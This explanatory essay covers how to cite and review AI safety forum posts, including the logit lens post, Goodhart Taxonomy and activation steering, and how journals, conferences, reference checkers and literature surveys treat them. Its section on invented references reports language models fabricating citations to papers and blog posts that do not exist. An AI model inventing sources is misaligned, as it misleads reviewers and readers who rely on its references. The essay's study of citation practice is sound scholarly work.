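**A work with many authors.** For *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which has 26 authors, APA lists the first nineteen and the last, Chicago lists the first three, and MLA lists only the first. The BibTeX entry should contain all 26, so that each journal's style can shorten the list. The beginning and end of a forum post are also worth reading, because people sometimes name co-authors there who are missing from the byline.

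**An unsigned company post.** If a page names no author, the company takes that place:

> Anthropic. (2023, March 8). *Core views on AI safety: When, why, what, and how*. URL

APA omits the site's name here because it would repeat the author's. This format is only for pages that list no individual authors anywhere. Many company posts list them at the end or in a suggested citation.

Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum's post on grokking grew into a conference paper with a different title and more authors. The post and the paper need separate references, since a citation of one does not identify the other. An author who cites the post to show when the idea first appeared can add "later developed into" and the paper's title in the note field. The tuned lens paper does not replace the logit lens post in the same way, because other researchers wrote it and it proposes a different method. One reason for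 the new method was that, in one of the paper's examples, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B.

### Where journals put a web page

A style guide determines what a reference looks like, but a journal can still restrict which works go in its reference list.

*Nature* reserves its numbered list mainly for published papers and for preprints on recognised servers. Its formatting guide also gives a format for websites, with the authors if known, the page's title, the full address and the year of posting. An author could cite nostalgebraist's post this way, but an editor could reasonably ask for the link to go in the text instead. Some other journals in the Nature group have told authors to put website addresses in parentheses in the text. *Scientific Reports*, from the same publisher, includes a blog post among its sample references.

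*Science* has a numbered list called "References and Notes", which can contain explanatory notes as well as publications, so it can also include web pages. *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal, follows AMA style, which puts websites in the numbered list with an access date before the address. It cites personal communications, such as emails, in the text instead, but a public forum post doesn't count as a personal communication, even if it is written like one.

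The machine learning conference NeurIPS has the most relaxed rules. It has long accepted any citation style that authors use consistently. References don't count towards its page limit, so authors don't need to leave out a post to save space.

| Venue | Where a forum post can go |
|---|---|
| *Nature* | Numbered list, at the editor's discretion |
| Some other Nature journals | In the text only |
| *Scientific Reports* | Numbered list |
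| *Science* | Numbered list of references and notes |
| *JAMA* | Numbered list |
| NeurIPS | Reference list, in any consistent style |

Journals sometimes revise their instructions, and copy-editors don't always apply them consistently, so it helps to check the current version and a few recent articles before submitting.

### How placement affects citation counts

Indexes take citations from reference lists, so ten articles could explain the logit lens in detail and link to the post in parentheses without raising its citation count.

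Chicago style can also keep a post out of the bibliography, even without a rule from the journal. Purdue OWL says writers generally cite blog entries only in notes, unless they cite the blog often. University of Queensland's *Chicago 18th edition notes and bibliography*, however, gives both a footnote and a bibliography entry for each of its examples. A policy researcher who follows Purdue's advice might therefore cite a post only in a footnote, where an index is less likely to pick it up. Purdue's advice on social media allows a bibliography entry for a post that the writer discusses in depth, and a forum post that supplies a paper's main method meets that standard.

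Including a post in the reference list doesn't guarantee that an index will count the citation, but it is a step the citing author controls. If a journal won't allow web pages in the list, the author can ask whether it would accept a deposited copy with a DOI.

GreaterWrong lists at least sixty posts and comments, from September 2020 to July 2026, that link to nostalgebraist's post. None of those links would count as a citation under Google's published rules, but they are good evidence that people in the field kept using the idea.

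### A template is not an endorsement

APA provides templates for citing tweets and Reddit threads as well as journal articles. These citations show where a claim came from, but readers still have to decide whether to believe it. Lund University gives students the APA format for blog posts and tells them to cite a blog only when it is the primary source for the information. Massey University's *Referencing online material in MLA* is stricter and warns that many websites aren't appropriate for academic assignments because they lack the quality controls of printed material.

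nostalgebraist's post passes Lund's test as the source of the logit lens. It is weaker evidence for general claims about how language models think, since it rests mainly on a few passages of text and nostalgebraist warns that the lens shows only some of what is going on inside the model. A paper could rightly cite the post for the method and still need other evidence that the method works on a different model.

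Ordinary reference styles don't show whether a work was peer reviewed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, does so in a diagram near the beginning, where citations to formally published work are orange and citations to research without peer review are green. The colours show only publication status, so a careful forum post and a careless preprint would both be green.

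## How do peer reviewers treat posts that authors cite or leave out?

Reviewers can fault a paper for leaving out relevant work or for relying on work they don't trust, and a forum post can draw either complaint. The main machine learning conferences have written rules about missing references. These rules protect authors who did not know about work that had not been peer reviewed, but they mostly don't protect authors who used such work without acknowledging it.

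Since 2025, conferences have also rejected papers for citing works that don't exist, often ones that a language model invented. The software that looks for such references can wrongly flag a real web page as fake.

### Not knowing a post and not crediting it

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs several of the leading conferences on language processing, tells authors to cite all relevant earlier work, in whatever form it appeared. They must also credit anything that influenced them. ACL expects authors to know the refereed publications in their area, but may excuse them for missing unpublished work, especially if it is recent or few people have cited it. A reviewer who knows of a relevant preprint should point it out so that the authors can discuss it in the final version, but should not mark the paper down for omitting it.

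The exception is reasonable because a diligent author can search the refereed proceedings, but nobody can read everything that appears online. It covers only authors who didn't know about the work. A researcher who learned the logit lens from nostalgebraist's post and used it in a paper has to cite the post. ACL could excuse a second researcher who thought of the same method independently, although a claim not to have known about the post becomes less plausible as more papers cite it. Once a reviewer mentions the post, the second researcher should cite it too.

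Reviewers often can't tell whether a researcher knew about a post and left it out or never saw it, because the reference is missing either way. Sometimes there are clues, such as when a submission calls its method a "logit lens" and cites nobody. Its authors almost certainly got the name from somewhere.

ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to ACL's conferences, tells reviewers to count a missing reference against a paper only if the work is highly relevant and was published at least three months before the deadline. Putting a paper on arXiv does not count as publishing it. Reviewers should list other missing references as suggestions. Taken literally, this means a missing forum post would be only a suggestion even if the authors had plainly borrowed from it. That seems to conflict with the duty ACL gives authors to credit their influences, so the test makes more sense for honest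 oversights.

ICLR had a similar policy in 2026. Authors did not have to compare their work with papers found only on arXiv, and reviewers could not reject a paper for lacking such a comparison. ICLR was willing to excuse authors for not knowing about unrefereed papers, but it "strongly encouraged" them to cite the related ones they did know, which is weaker than ACL's "must".

The NeurIPS 2025 call for papers most clearly separated the duty to cite earlier work from the duty to improve on it. Papers that had appeared online in roughly the last two and a half months counted as contemporaneous, so reviewers would not reject a submission for failing to outdo them. But authors had to cite any paper that had influenced them as prior work, however new it was.

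ICML's rules are harder to interpret. Its *Peer-review Ethics* requires authors to cite "publications" that significantly influenced them, and to cite others' "work" properly if they use it. Authors don't have to discuss works made public less than two months before the deadline. For the 2025 conference, ICML told reviewers to use their judgement about unrefereed papers and follow the best practices of the subfield. Reviewers therefore have more reason to take forum posts seriously in interpretability, where researchers routinely cite web pages, than in subfields where hardly anyone does.

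Authors who cite their own posts can reveal who wrote a submission, which reviewers are not supposed to know. ICLR tells authors submitting to its 2027 conference to cite their earlier arXiv papers in the third person, and not to refer to an arXiv paper that is nearly identical to the submission. By the same logic, someone who turns a LessWrong post into a conference paper would have to leave the post out until the review is over. A reviewer who recognises the post should not assume that the author is hiding a source.

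### Is a forum post a preprint?

None of these rules mentions forum posts. ACL used to define a preprint as any non-refereed paper that its authors had posted online, on arXiv or elsewhere. That definition was written for an anonymity rule that doesn't apply to papers submitted since January 2024, so it doesn't formally govern citations. Under it, nostalgebraist's post would probably count as a preprint, since it presents a method and results. Evan Hubinger's comment on the post is less obviously a paper, since it suggests an experiment in a few sentences.

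Authors can be excused for not knowing about a post, whether or not it counts as a preprint. If it is too informal to count as one, reviewers have even less reason to expect authors to have found it. But ACL requires authors to give credit for work they draw on however it was made public, so an author who took an idea from a post must credit it even if the post wasn't a paper.

Time limits, such as a rule that exempts work from the last two months, are harder to apply to forum posts because authors can add results after the publication date. nostalgebraist did this without dating the addition. The fairest approach is probably to treat a substantial addition as new work and use LessWrong's revision history to date it.

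ACL most readily excuses authors for leaving out work that few people have cited. A post that Google Scholar has missed may look uncited even when many people have used it, which makes it easier to excuse the next author who leaves it out. Whether the post gets cited then depends on reviewers who happen to have read it. ACL asks reviewers to mention any relevant public research they know of, wherever they found it, so a reviewer who reads the Alignment Forum can ask for a citation.

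### What reviewers have done

The best figures on reviewers' behaviour are old and concern preprints. *Report on ACL Survey on Preprint Publishing and Reviewing* (Foster, Hearst and colleagues, 2017) covers 623 complete responses, from about a fifth of ACL's members. Although 86% of respondents read preprints at least sometimes, only 54% cited them at least sometimes. Of the 282 who tended not to cite them, 93% said they would rather cite a published version if there was one. That reason doesn't apply to web-only work. Some also distrusted preprints because nobody had reviewed them, an objection that applies at least as strongly to forum posts.

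Of the 472 respondents who had reviewed for ACL, 14% said they penalised a paper for not citing a very relevant preprint, and 20% said they did so for not comparing results with such a preprint. Around 40% would comment on the omission without changing their recommendation. A few penalised papers that cited preprints extensively.

The survey predates both the Alignment Forum and ACL's current rules, and preprints have become much more common since then, so safety researchers in 2026 can't use it to judge how likely a reviewer is to object to a LessWrong link.

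ICLR's reviewer guide includes a real review that objects to an unrefereed source. The reviewer recommended rejecting a paper on reinforcement learning, partly because it relied on a workshop paper to show that the problem it addressed existed. ICLR had rejected the conference version of that workshop paper in 2018, after reviewers found serious faults. The new paper's reviewer concluded that the workshop paper was "not work to build upon".

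The reviewer objected to the paper's use of the workshop paper as evidence, and would have had much less reason to complain if the paper had cited it only to say who first suggested the idea. For the same reason, authors who cite a forum post only for its idea are less likely to face this objection.

ICLR publishes its reviews on OpenReview, a website for peer review, so anyone can look there for similar disputes about forum posts. These disputes would be useful examples, but they would not show how often posts affect reviews. A reviewer may lower a score because of a blog citation without saying so, and reviewers who see no problem with a post have no reason to mention it.

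### Invented references

GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, ran its reference checker on 300 of the roughly 20,000 papers under review for ICLR 2026. Esau, Shmatko and colleagues report in *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions* that the checker flagged 90 papers, and that people at the company confirmed an invented reference in 50 of them. Three to five reviewers had already read each paper, and most had missed the invented references.

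One of the 50, a paper on sparse autoencoders, credited a real study to five researchers who hadn't written it but had written a different paper on sparse autoencoders together. Another cited a post on the "DeepMind Safety Blog" about applying interpretability tools to a model's written reasoning. The blog is real, but the checker found no such post, and the address in the reference was for something about AI scheming. Language models can therefore invent web-only sources as well as papers, and a reviewer could have caught this one by clicking the link.

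GPTZero then scanned 4,841 papers that NeurIPS had accepted in 2025. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, report at least 100 invented references, which *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) traces to 53 papers, or about 1%. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, used a different checker and found that roughly 5% of NeurIPS papers from 2025 had at least two likely invented references. GPTZero's staff confirmed each case by hand and presented their total as a minimum, which may partly explain their lower figure.

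Conferences disagree about how serious invented references are. NeurIPS had told its 2025 reviewers to flag them, but its board responded to GPTZero's findings by saying that the papers' content was "not necessarily invalidated". An author might, for instance, have asked a language model to format a real reference and not noticed that it changed the details. In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica objects that references are part of the evidence for a paper's claims, so conferences should treat invented ones like invented experimental results.

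ICLR and ACL have been stricter about invented references. ICLR treats them as a breach of its code of ethics, though it acts only when a senior reviewer finds concrete evidence. In 2026, ACL rejected over 100 papers it had already accepted, after software flagged their references and senior organisers confirmed that the cited works didn't exist. It later decided that the authors would have to resubmit through the normal process.

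In 2026, another language-processing conference, EMNLP, used GPTZero to check every reference in every submission. *258篇论文因参考文献问题被拒* (2026), a blog post by the writing-software company Paperpal, reports that EMNLP rejected 258 papers over their references. EACL, a sister conference, will use the same checker in 2027. It warns that a single unverifiable reference may lead to rejection, and that all the paper's authors may lose the right to present there for two years.

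### How a checker looks for a reference

A checker extracts the reference list from a paper and splits each entry into title, authors and other details. If the entry has a DOI or arXiv number, the checker can look it up and compare the registered title with the cited one. Otherwise it searches for the title in databases such as Crossref and OpenAlex.

Authors often misquote titles slightly, so the software accepts a close match. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, score the similarity of two titles as

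$$1 - \frac{d}{\text{length of the longer title}}$$

where *d* is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one title into the other. They flag a reference if no title in their databases scores at least 0.9.

Ignoring differences in capitalization, "interpreting GPT: the logit lens" has 32 characters. If an author types "logits" by mistake, *d* is 1 and the score is 0.97, which passes. If the author shortens the title to "the logit lens", *d* is 18 and the score drops to 0.44. The checker would flag that reference even if its database included the post, which it probably doesn't.

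Sakai and colleagues applied this method to 17,842 papers from ACL conferences and workshops in 2024 and 2025. It flagged 2,950 papers, and checking by hand confirmed an invented reference in 295 of them, only 20 of which were from 2024. When a paper had just one flagged reference, it was usually a false alarm. Only 123 of these 2,256 papers had cited something that didn't exist.

Few if any of those false alarms would have involved forum posts, because Sakai and colleagues checked only references that mentioned arXiv or an ACL venue. Russinovich and colleagues also base their main figures on references that look like academic papers. Neither study is a good guide to how checkers handle LessWrong posts.

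### Do real web pages get flagged?

In January 2026 İlter reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to a source. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, retracted that result after checking the same papers again and finding that his software had caused most of the failures. When it extracted text from PDFs, it sometimes joined a DOI to the words after it, and it mistook fragments of tables for references. He then used the authors' LaTeX files instead and found 9,281 references, 13 of which he judged to be invented.

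His new software put 261 references in a separate category for web pages, software and similar sources. It failed to recognise another 79, most often blog posts, model cards, technical reports and theses, and these were among the 326 doubtful references that needed a closer look. A second search still could not find 138 references, of which 57 were real sources of this kind, 7 were invented, and nearly all the rest were real scholarly works. Anyone who treated all 138 as fake would have made about 18 false accusations for every correct one.

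İlter used an AI model to help judge the doubtful cases, and no one else checked his verdicts. Even if he misjudged a few, *not found* is still a poor test for web-only work.

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five checkers on 104 references they had verified by hand. Of these references, 71 were sound and 33 were invented or had other serious problems.

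| Checker | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) | Where it searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | Crossref, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | ACL's own archive, arXiv, DBLP (a computer science index) |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | Crossref, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, arXiv and others |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | Semantic Scholar, Crossref, DBLP, OpenAlex |
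| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | Five scholarly databases, then the web |

Even the checker with the fewest false alarms flagged more than a quarter of the sound references. Badalova and Mayr don't report how many of these were web pages, and they attribute the errors to badly extracted text, incomplete metadata and gaps in the databases. But most forum posts are missing from the databases in the table, so a checker that searches only those databases can't confirm them.

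Searching the web helps reference checkers. RefChecker searches it for references that it can't find in its databases, but only if the user has connected it to a language model, according to its page on PyPI, a site for Python software. GPTZero's checker also searches the web and tests links, so it should find a live LessWrong post. It might have more trouble with a company blog that blocks automated visitors. Esau and colleagues acknowledge that the checker flags real unpublished works that it can't match to anything online.

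EMNLP and EACL say they aim to find references that "do not exist in academic databases". Taken literally, that would include almost every forum post. But senior organisers at both conferences examine the flagged entries, as they did at ACL, and someone who clicks a working link will see that the post exists. A paper is much more likely to be rejected if a cited post has disappeared, because it can look the same as an invented one. ICLR lets authors submit only one paper in 2027 if neither they nor their co-authors have published at a major venue, so a mistake there could use up a newcomer's only submission that year.

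Authors can make the organisers' job easier by copying the title exactly from the page, giving the full URL and labelling the source as a forum post. The best protection is a link to an archived copy, which proves that the post existed even if its author later deletes it.

### Reviewing the posts themselves

Conference reviewers judge the paper that cites a post and rarely have time to check the post itself. A few people have tried to review forum posts directly.

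In 2021 Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret asked Alignment Forum readers to suggest posts, and wrote reviews as close to academic peer review as they could. They wanted to find out how much useful feedback reviewers could give if they treated reviewing as a job, and whether alignment researchers could review work far from their own. The posts they reviewed included Daniel Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, a thought experiment about what AI developers could do with a trillion times more computing power, and Abram Demski's research agenda *Learning Normativity*. The reviews were careful, but they were separate posts, so a reader who follows a citation to the original could easily miss them. The reviewers also had no power to reject a post, and the project did not become a regular service.

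LessWrong has a larger and less formal process. Since 2019 its members have spent part of each winter nominating, reviewing and voting on posts that are at least a year old, which gives them time to see whether an idea has held up. But members don't have to check a post before voting for it, just as with ordinary upvotes.

Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI got a more thorough review. Open Philanthropy, the funder he worked for, asked outside experts to review it, and he published their reviews in December 2021. The reviewers' own probabilities for the catastrophe he described ranged from far below 1% to more than 75%. When citing the report for his estimate, it helps to cite the reviews too, since they show how much informed readers disagreed.

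The Alignment Journal is the most ambitious attempt, because it can accept or reject papers. Reviewing a hundred important posts would cost around $85,000 at the rate of its trial run. A large funder could afford that, though finding enough qualified reviewers could be harder.

Acceptance by a journal would also change how conferences treat the work. Under ICLR's 2026 rules, a forum post counted as unrefereed even if it had ten excellent public reviews, and authors could be excused for not knowing about it. That excuse no longer applies if a peer-reviewed journal publishes the same research. ACL would then expect authors to cite the journal version alongside the post or instead of it.

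## What do surveys of the field miss when they leave posts out?

Peer review also affects what newcomers and policymakers learn about a field, because they often rely on literature surveys instead of reading the original research. Some surveys draw mainly on databases that don't index forum posts, so they can miss a post that started a whole line of research.

### A review built from journal databases

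In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) wanted to challenge the idea that AI safety is mainly about existential risk, the danger that advanced AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. They searched Web of Science and Scopus for papers whose title, abstract or keywords included a term for AI or machine learning and a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The papers also had to mention a stage in a system's life, such as design or deployment.

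The search ended on 1 November 2023 and found 2,666 papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also followed citations from 11 influential papers to catch important work that had not been peer reviewed, and this added another 117. After they dropped papers that weren't mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use, 383 remained.

They sorted the risks in these papers into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, where a model fails because its data contain errors or unusual examples. The rarest was undesirable behaviour, which includes whether an AI system would let people correct it and what might happen if it could rewrite its own code. They concluded that safety researchers work on a wide range of practical problems with current systems, much as engineers have long done for aircraft and medicines. They therefore argued that the field should define itself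 broadly enough to include people who don't share the concern about existential risk.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left LessWrong and the Alignment Forum out of their review, although they describe both as central to certain communities. They write that a truly comprehensive review would ideally analyse posts there too. They call their sample "primarily" peer-reviewed because following citations brought in some arXiv papers, and they acknowledge that they may have missed other important preprints.

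### How forum posts differ from arXiv papers

*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,138 Alignment Forum posts, 707 arXiv papers and 1,326 items from blogs and personal websites, among other sources. It compared topics only for the forum and arXiv, the two largest sources that didn't overlap much.

A language model trained on scientific papers turned each text's title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects got similar lists. An algorithm then sorted the texts into five groups. Kirchner and colleagues chose each group's name by looking at who had written the most in it, and checked the names against the most common words.

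Three of the groups were mostly on the Alignment Forum: the conceptual foundations of alignment, human values, and AI governance. The two more applied groups were mostly on arXiv: AI systems that act in an environment, such as robots, and systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models. The most prolific author in the foundations group was Stuart Armstrong, with 154 items, and in the group on acting systems it was Sergey Levine, with 55. A survey of only one site would therefore give a different impression of what the field studies and who leads it.

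The division is probably real, but the method may exaggerate it. Forum authors and academics describe similar ideas in different language, so some texts may have ended up in different groups because of their style. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of five groups was partly subjective. They left the blogs out of this comparison but thought this was unlikely to bias it strongly, because authors often copy or announce blog posts on the Alignment Forum.

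The way a survey collects papers can create a false trend. In Kirchner and colleagues' first count, the number of alignment papers on arXiv seemed to fall sharply after 2019 because they had started from a list made in 2020 and extended it by hand, missing many newer papers. They then trained a classifier to recognise alignment papers and ran it on arXiv's artificial intelligence section, which added 4,621 papers. The fall disappeared, and arXiv papers now outnumbered forum posts by more than two to one instead of the other way round.

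The new total is only a rough estimate. Given one alignment paper and one paper that an alignment paper had cited, the classifier would score the alignment paper higher about three times in four, so some of the 4,621 are probably about something else. The proportions are also more than four years old and may no longer hold.

### Would the forums have changed the conclusion?

Part of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's conclusion would hold whatever sources they used. Their 383 papers show that a lot of safety research deals with practical problems, and adding a thousand posts about existential risk wouldn't change that. The case for a broad definition also rests partly on values, such as not wanting to exclude researchers who care about safety for reasons other than existential risk.

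The ranking of the eight risks is much less reliable. "Robust" is a standard word in statistics for methods that tolerate bad data, so searching for it probably helped put noise and outliers at the top. The rarest type, undesirable behaviour, covers questions that theorists have discussed at length on the Alignment Forum. About one in seven of the review's candidates qualified for the final sample. If the same share of the forum posts that Kirchner and colleagues collected had qualified, the sample would have grown by about 300 works, and undesirable behaviour could have moved well up the list.

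The review is therefore good evidence that peer-reviewed safety research is broad, but weak evidence of how much attention the whole field gives to each problem. Citing it to show that few researchers worry about uncontrollable AI would misuse it.

The survey's picture of interpretability is also incomplete. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list two examples of work on monitoring AI systems: tests of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that influenced a model, and a method for finding human concepts inside image-recognition networks. They chose their examples by citation count, which favours older papers and those that indexes handle well. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* came out four weeks before their search ended, but a search of Scopus and Web of Science would not have found it because it was on the company's own site.

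### Labels instead of exclusion

Barez and colleagues include unrefereed research in their 2026 survey of interpretability and mark its citations in green. They could hardly have left it out. One section of the survey is about the logit lens, which comes from a forum post, and they cite *Scaling Monosemanticity* as one of two works that made it possible to extract features from very large models.

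The green group includes preprints, technical reports, workshop papers and blog posts. Barez and colleagues warn readers not to assume that green work is worse, since some of it comes from leading organisations that may have reviewed it thoroughly themselves. They still recommend caution and suggest checking whether a green source has since been formally published.

This colour coding is better than hiding the difference or excluding the posts, but the green group is too broad. Workshop papers have usually had at least a light review, a preprint may be an early copy of a paper that a conference later accepted, and a blog post may have had no review. To find out how much the survey relies on blog posts, a reader would have to look up each green reference. A letter for each kind of publication would take up no more space than a colour and would still work in a black-and-white printout.

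In the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit on AI safety, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe their sources as "a broad range of scientific, technical, and socioeconomic evidence" from before December 2025. They don't limit themselves to peer-reviewed work. The edition has 1,451 references, according to a summary by the think tank BISI, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The references include journal articles, preprints, company documents about individual models, and at least one blog post.

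An asterisk in the reference list means that an AI company published the work or that more than half of its authors worked for one. It marks a possible conflict of interest and does not show whether the work was peer reviewed. An article in *Nature* about deep learning has no asterisk, and neither does a post on the blog of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation. An independent researcher's LessWrong post would not get one either.

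Bengio and colleagues don't seem to apply their definition of the asterisk consistently. Their list has no asterisk beside the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, which came mostly from Google researchers, or beside an influential 2022 paper by OpenAI staff on training models to follow instructions. It cites both as NeurIPS papers. *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, also by Google researchers, has an asterisk. It appeared at ICLR, but the list cites the arXiv copy. The asterisk may therefore depend partly on whether the list cites a peer-reviewed version, which the definition doesn't mention.

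The report's main safeguard is the review of its own text. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. Senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and a panel with members from over 30 countries and international organisations then comment on a combined draft. Reviewers can object if the report relies too heavily on a weak source. The companies include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose publications the report cites. The writers have the final say on the content.

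### Reasons to leave posts out

A rule that admits only peer-reviewed work is easy to check, because anyone with access to Scopus can see whether a paper is there. Choosing which blogs count as research takes judgement. Kirchner and colleagues took 278 of their 1,326 blog items from Qualia Computing, a site mainly about consciousness. Another team could reasonably have left that site out and had about a fifth fewer blog items.

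Database searches are also easier to repeat than web searches. Garousi, Felderer and Mäntylä (2017), in *Guidelines for including grey literature and conducting multivocal literature reviews*, describe a review of software testing in which a Google search returned 1,330,000 results. The reviewers looked at the first 100 and continued only if the last page still had something useful. Anyone who repeated the search a year later would probably get different results. This is less of a problem for the Alignment Forum, because a researcher can download every post and publish the list, as Kirchner and colleagues did. Later edits and deletions would still cause differences unless the researcher also saved the text.

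Excluding posts also limits self-promotion. Without peer review, an author can publish ten posts on one idea, and a company can publish as many favourable reports on its own products as it likes. A survey that only counts documents would treat each one as separate evidence. Journal authors promote themselves too, but peer review slows them down.

### Rules for including posts

The strongest reason to include posts is that the published literature isn't a representative sample of research. Small or negative results often never become papers, and those that do can take years to appear. Garousi and colleagues mention a medical review that got 75% to 85% of its results from unpublished sources, after searching the websites of health ministries and drug-control agencies. They caution that the unpublished work a reviewer finds may not be representative, so adding it can reduce one bias and introduce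 another.

Garousi and colleagues wrote their guidelines for software engineering, where blog posts are mostly by people describing their own practice. They list seven questions for deciding whether to include such material, and suggest including it if the answer to any of them is yes. AI safety would easily qualify, since one question is whether formal evidence is scarce or of poor quality, and another is whether practitioners have written a lot on the subject. But the test is too easy to pass to be much help, and Garousi and colleagues themselves say that the answer to one of the questions would nearly always be yes in their field.

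More usefully, they recommend leaving posts out when reviewing mature subjects studied mostly by academics, such as the mathematics of checking that software is correct. By that standard, a review of how to defend image classifiers against manipulated pictures could probably ignore the forums, but a review of alignment theory would need to include them because much of that work is on the Alignment Forum.

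Garousi and colleagues also provide a checklist for judging individual sources, with up to one point for each of 20 questions. It covers the author's expertise, method, objectivity and influence, among other things. Only one question is about the type of outlet, and blogs get zero for it. Garousi and colleagues tried the checklist on five sources about which software tests to automate:

| Source | Points for outlet | Total out of 20 |
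|---|---|---|
| White paper | 1 | 19 |
| Another white paper | 1 | 16 |
| YouTube video | 0.5 | 15.5 |
| Blog post | 0 | 13 |
| Bachelor's thesis | 1 | 12 |

The blog post scored higher than the thesis despite getting no points for its outlet, and all five passed the suggested threshold of 10. A LessWrong post could pass too, although one by a pseudonymous author might lose points because readers can't connect the author with an employer. The total can mislead because a clear date earns as many points as conclusions that the data support. A survey should set a few minimum requirements before adding up the points.

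Researchers disagree about what those requirements should be. *Practitioner-generated blog posts as evidence for software engineering research* (Rainer and Williams, 2020) reports how 44 software engineering researchers answered questions about practitioners' blogs. The average credibility rating was 2.7, on a scale where 0 meant that no blog post was credible, and the most common rating was 3. The average excludes one person whose answers seemed inconsistent, and who wrote that if researchers trusted blogs, "we might as well stop doing scientific research".

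Of the people who trusted blogs most, 71% called reasoning extremely important, while those who trusted blogs least put more weight on data. The survey was small, and Rainer and Williams invited committee members from two conferences on empirical research, who may be unusually sceptical of opinion pieces. Even so, the same disagreement could easily arise over alignment posts. A reader can check the reasoning in a theoretical post line by line, but an experimental post is hard to assess without the data and code.

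A survey could satisfy both groups by doing its main analysis twice, with and without posts, and reporting what changes. When a post and a paper describe the same study, the reviewers should count them once. Garousi and colleagues cite a team that treated the peer-reviewed version as the main source and used the informal one for extra detail. This approach would suit the many forum posts that later became papers. For example, it would stop a survey from counting Nanda and Lieberum's work on grokking as two findings.

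## Who gains and who loses credit?

When a survey or reference list omits a post, its author loses credit that may later matter for a job or a grant. Authors can lose credit even when people cite them. For instance, if a paper links to the logit lens post in its text instead of its reference list, the citation may never enter an index. Citations may also go to a later paper about the same work, or readers may credit a company instead of the people who did the research. A pseudonymous author may be well known for a result but unable to put it on a CV without giving up the pseudonym.

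### From *Goodhart Taxonomy* to a paper

Scott Garrabrant posted *Goodhart Taxonomy* on LessWrong on 30 December 2017. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of alignment. He argued that Goodhart's law, under which a measure fails once it becomes a target, has at least four mechanisms.

A university that promotes researchers by how many papers they publish could run into all four variants of Goodhart's law. The count is only a rough guide to quality, so the people with the most papers will usually be weaker researchers than their counts suggest (regressional). The count may track quality among ordinary researchers but not for someone who publishes a paper a week (extremal). Good researchers may tend to publish more, but pushing a researcher to publish more doesn't make the research better (causal). And some people will split one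 study into three papers to get promoted (adversarial).

The following March, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) set out the taxonomy on arXiv. Garrabrant announced the paper in MIRI's *New paper* (2018), writing that David Manheim had "helped write up my taxonomy as a paper". But Manheim is the first author and submitted it.

That order isn't necessarily unfair. Manheim had pushed for the paper, had discussed Goodhart's law with Garrabrant before the post, and had written about it elsewhere. Some of the work of turning the post into a paper went into points where Manheim disagreed with the post. The abstract also says that the paper expands on an earlier discussion by Garrabrant, so anyone who opens the paper can see where the idea came from.

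Later authors mostly have no reason to go back to the post. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) credits the taxonomy to "Manheim and Garrabrant (2019)". Even *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, cites the paper for his idea, as "Manheim and Garrabrant (2018)". The two years refer to the same paper, which Manheim last revised in February 2019. Garrabrant is now listed second, but he is still named because references to a paper with two authors normally give both. If the paper had a third author, references would have been shortened to "Manheim et al.", leaving out his name.

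In 2022 Manheim reported that the paper had received 7 citations in its first year and 50 more since. Two other forum projects that he had helped turn into arXiv papers, on agent foundations and on modelling AI risk, had no recorded citations. Both had been out for less than two years, and Google Scholar is slow to record citations, so their counts may have risen since. Still, their early counts show that putting a paper on arXiv doesn't automatically bring citations.

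The Goodhart paper's citation count varies by index. RePEc, an economics index, lists only six works that cite Manheim and Garrabrant, and Manheim wrote one of them. The others include a report on financial regulation for the European Systemic Risk Board and an article about instruments in nuclear power plants. These citations probably come from people who don't search LessWrong for references, so they are better evidence than the total count that the paper reached people the post would have missed.

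### Who gets cited for activation steering?

In May 2023, Alex Turner and four co-authors posted *Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector*. They had found a cheap way to change what a language model writes without retraining it. They ran the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and recorded the lists of numbers (activations) that the model computed at one layer. They subtracted one list from the other and added the result, multiplied by a chosen strength, while the model processed a new prompt:

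$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + c\,(h_{\text{love}} - h_{\text{hate}})$$

Here *h* stands for the activations on the new prompt and *c* for the strength. Without steering, GPT-2-XL completed "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the "Love" vector added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) posted a paper about the method on arXiv that August as *Activation Addition* and later renamed it *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. The research therefore has three titles, two of them for the same arXiv record.

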